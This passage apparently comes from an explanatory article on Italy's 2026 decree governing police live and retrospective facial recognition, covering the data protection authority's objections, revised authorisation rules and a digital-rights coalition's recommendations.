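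If the police lack authorisation, they must switch the system off, delete the data and disregard the results. An exception covers data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". In its opinion of 14 July, the Garante had asked the government to define the exception in law, because leaving it vague could let the police keep images they should never have collected. The approved text refers only to the general 2018 decree on police data.

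The rules on retrospective recognition changed more. Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), the draft that the government sent to Parliament on 24 June, covered places and events with particular public-order needs. As Rijtano describes it, the police could have converted the faces of everyone present into biometric data and kept them for seven days. The Garante objected that this did not comply with the AI Act. Under the revised rules, the police may still photograph everyone and keep the pictures for seven days, but they create biometric data only after a crime. An officer who activates the system must also ask a prosecutor for authorisation within 24 hours, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

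The revision reduces the harm from a leak or an unauthorised search, since a folder of photographs is less useful than a searchable index of faces. It doesn't protect people from being photographed at a demonstration, and software can quickly index the faces once someone decides to do so. The revision would also supply much of the legal basis that the Olympic Stadium system lacked.

When presenting the draft in June, Piantedosi had promised "no Big Brother" and no mass filing. The minister cited a ban on biometric databases built by indiscriminately scraping the web, and a rule that no decision against a person may rest on a facial recognition result alone. In *AI Act all'italiana*, a critical commentary on the draft, Padella (2026) asks what else an officer would need, and whether a matching item of clothing would be enough. An officer who has already seen the software's suggestion may find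 weak evidence more convincing. After the August changes, il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) listed further safeguards, including checks by both a prosecutor and a judge and no permanent biometric archives.

The Hermes Center and StraLi belong to the Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali, a coalition that wanted a total ban on live and retrospective recognition. In its *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni nell’ambito del parere sull’A.G. n. 418*, the coalition asked Parliament at least to exclude demonstrations from the retrospective rules, limit the number of extensions for live use and stop the police from starting live recognition on an oral request. It also objected that the draft let the Interior Ministry set the operating threshold, the similarity score at which a live system reports a match. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also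 flags more innocent ones, so this apparently technical choice affects how many people the police stop by mistake.

The coalition also wanted the Garante to give Parliament an annual report on live and retrospective use, with error rates and the crimes involved. The report would supply much of what the SARI totals leave out. It seems the most useful of the proposals for anyone who accepts that the police will use the technology, because it would show whether the other safeguards work.

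Carrer was right that the limits on SARI in 2025 might not last, but live recognition became legal by a more open route than the one she warned about. In September 2025, before she spoke in Turin, Parliament had authorised the government to regulate police AI. The government published a draft, and objections from the Garante and campaigners helped to change it. This supports her argument that public scrutiny can restrain surveillance, though the police still gained a new power.

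Carrer is not known to have commented on the decree. The Hermes Center (2026) had welcomed a March extension of the moratorium on facial recognition cameras, which keeps it in place until Italy adopts a comprehensive law on the subject. The moratorium also stops private businesses, such as cinemas and supermarkets, from installing the cameras. Because the new recognition rules are for the police, it is unclear whether the decree counts as that comprehensive law.
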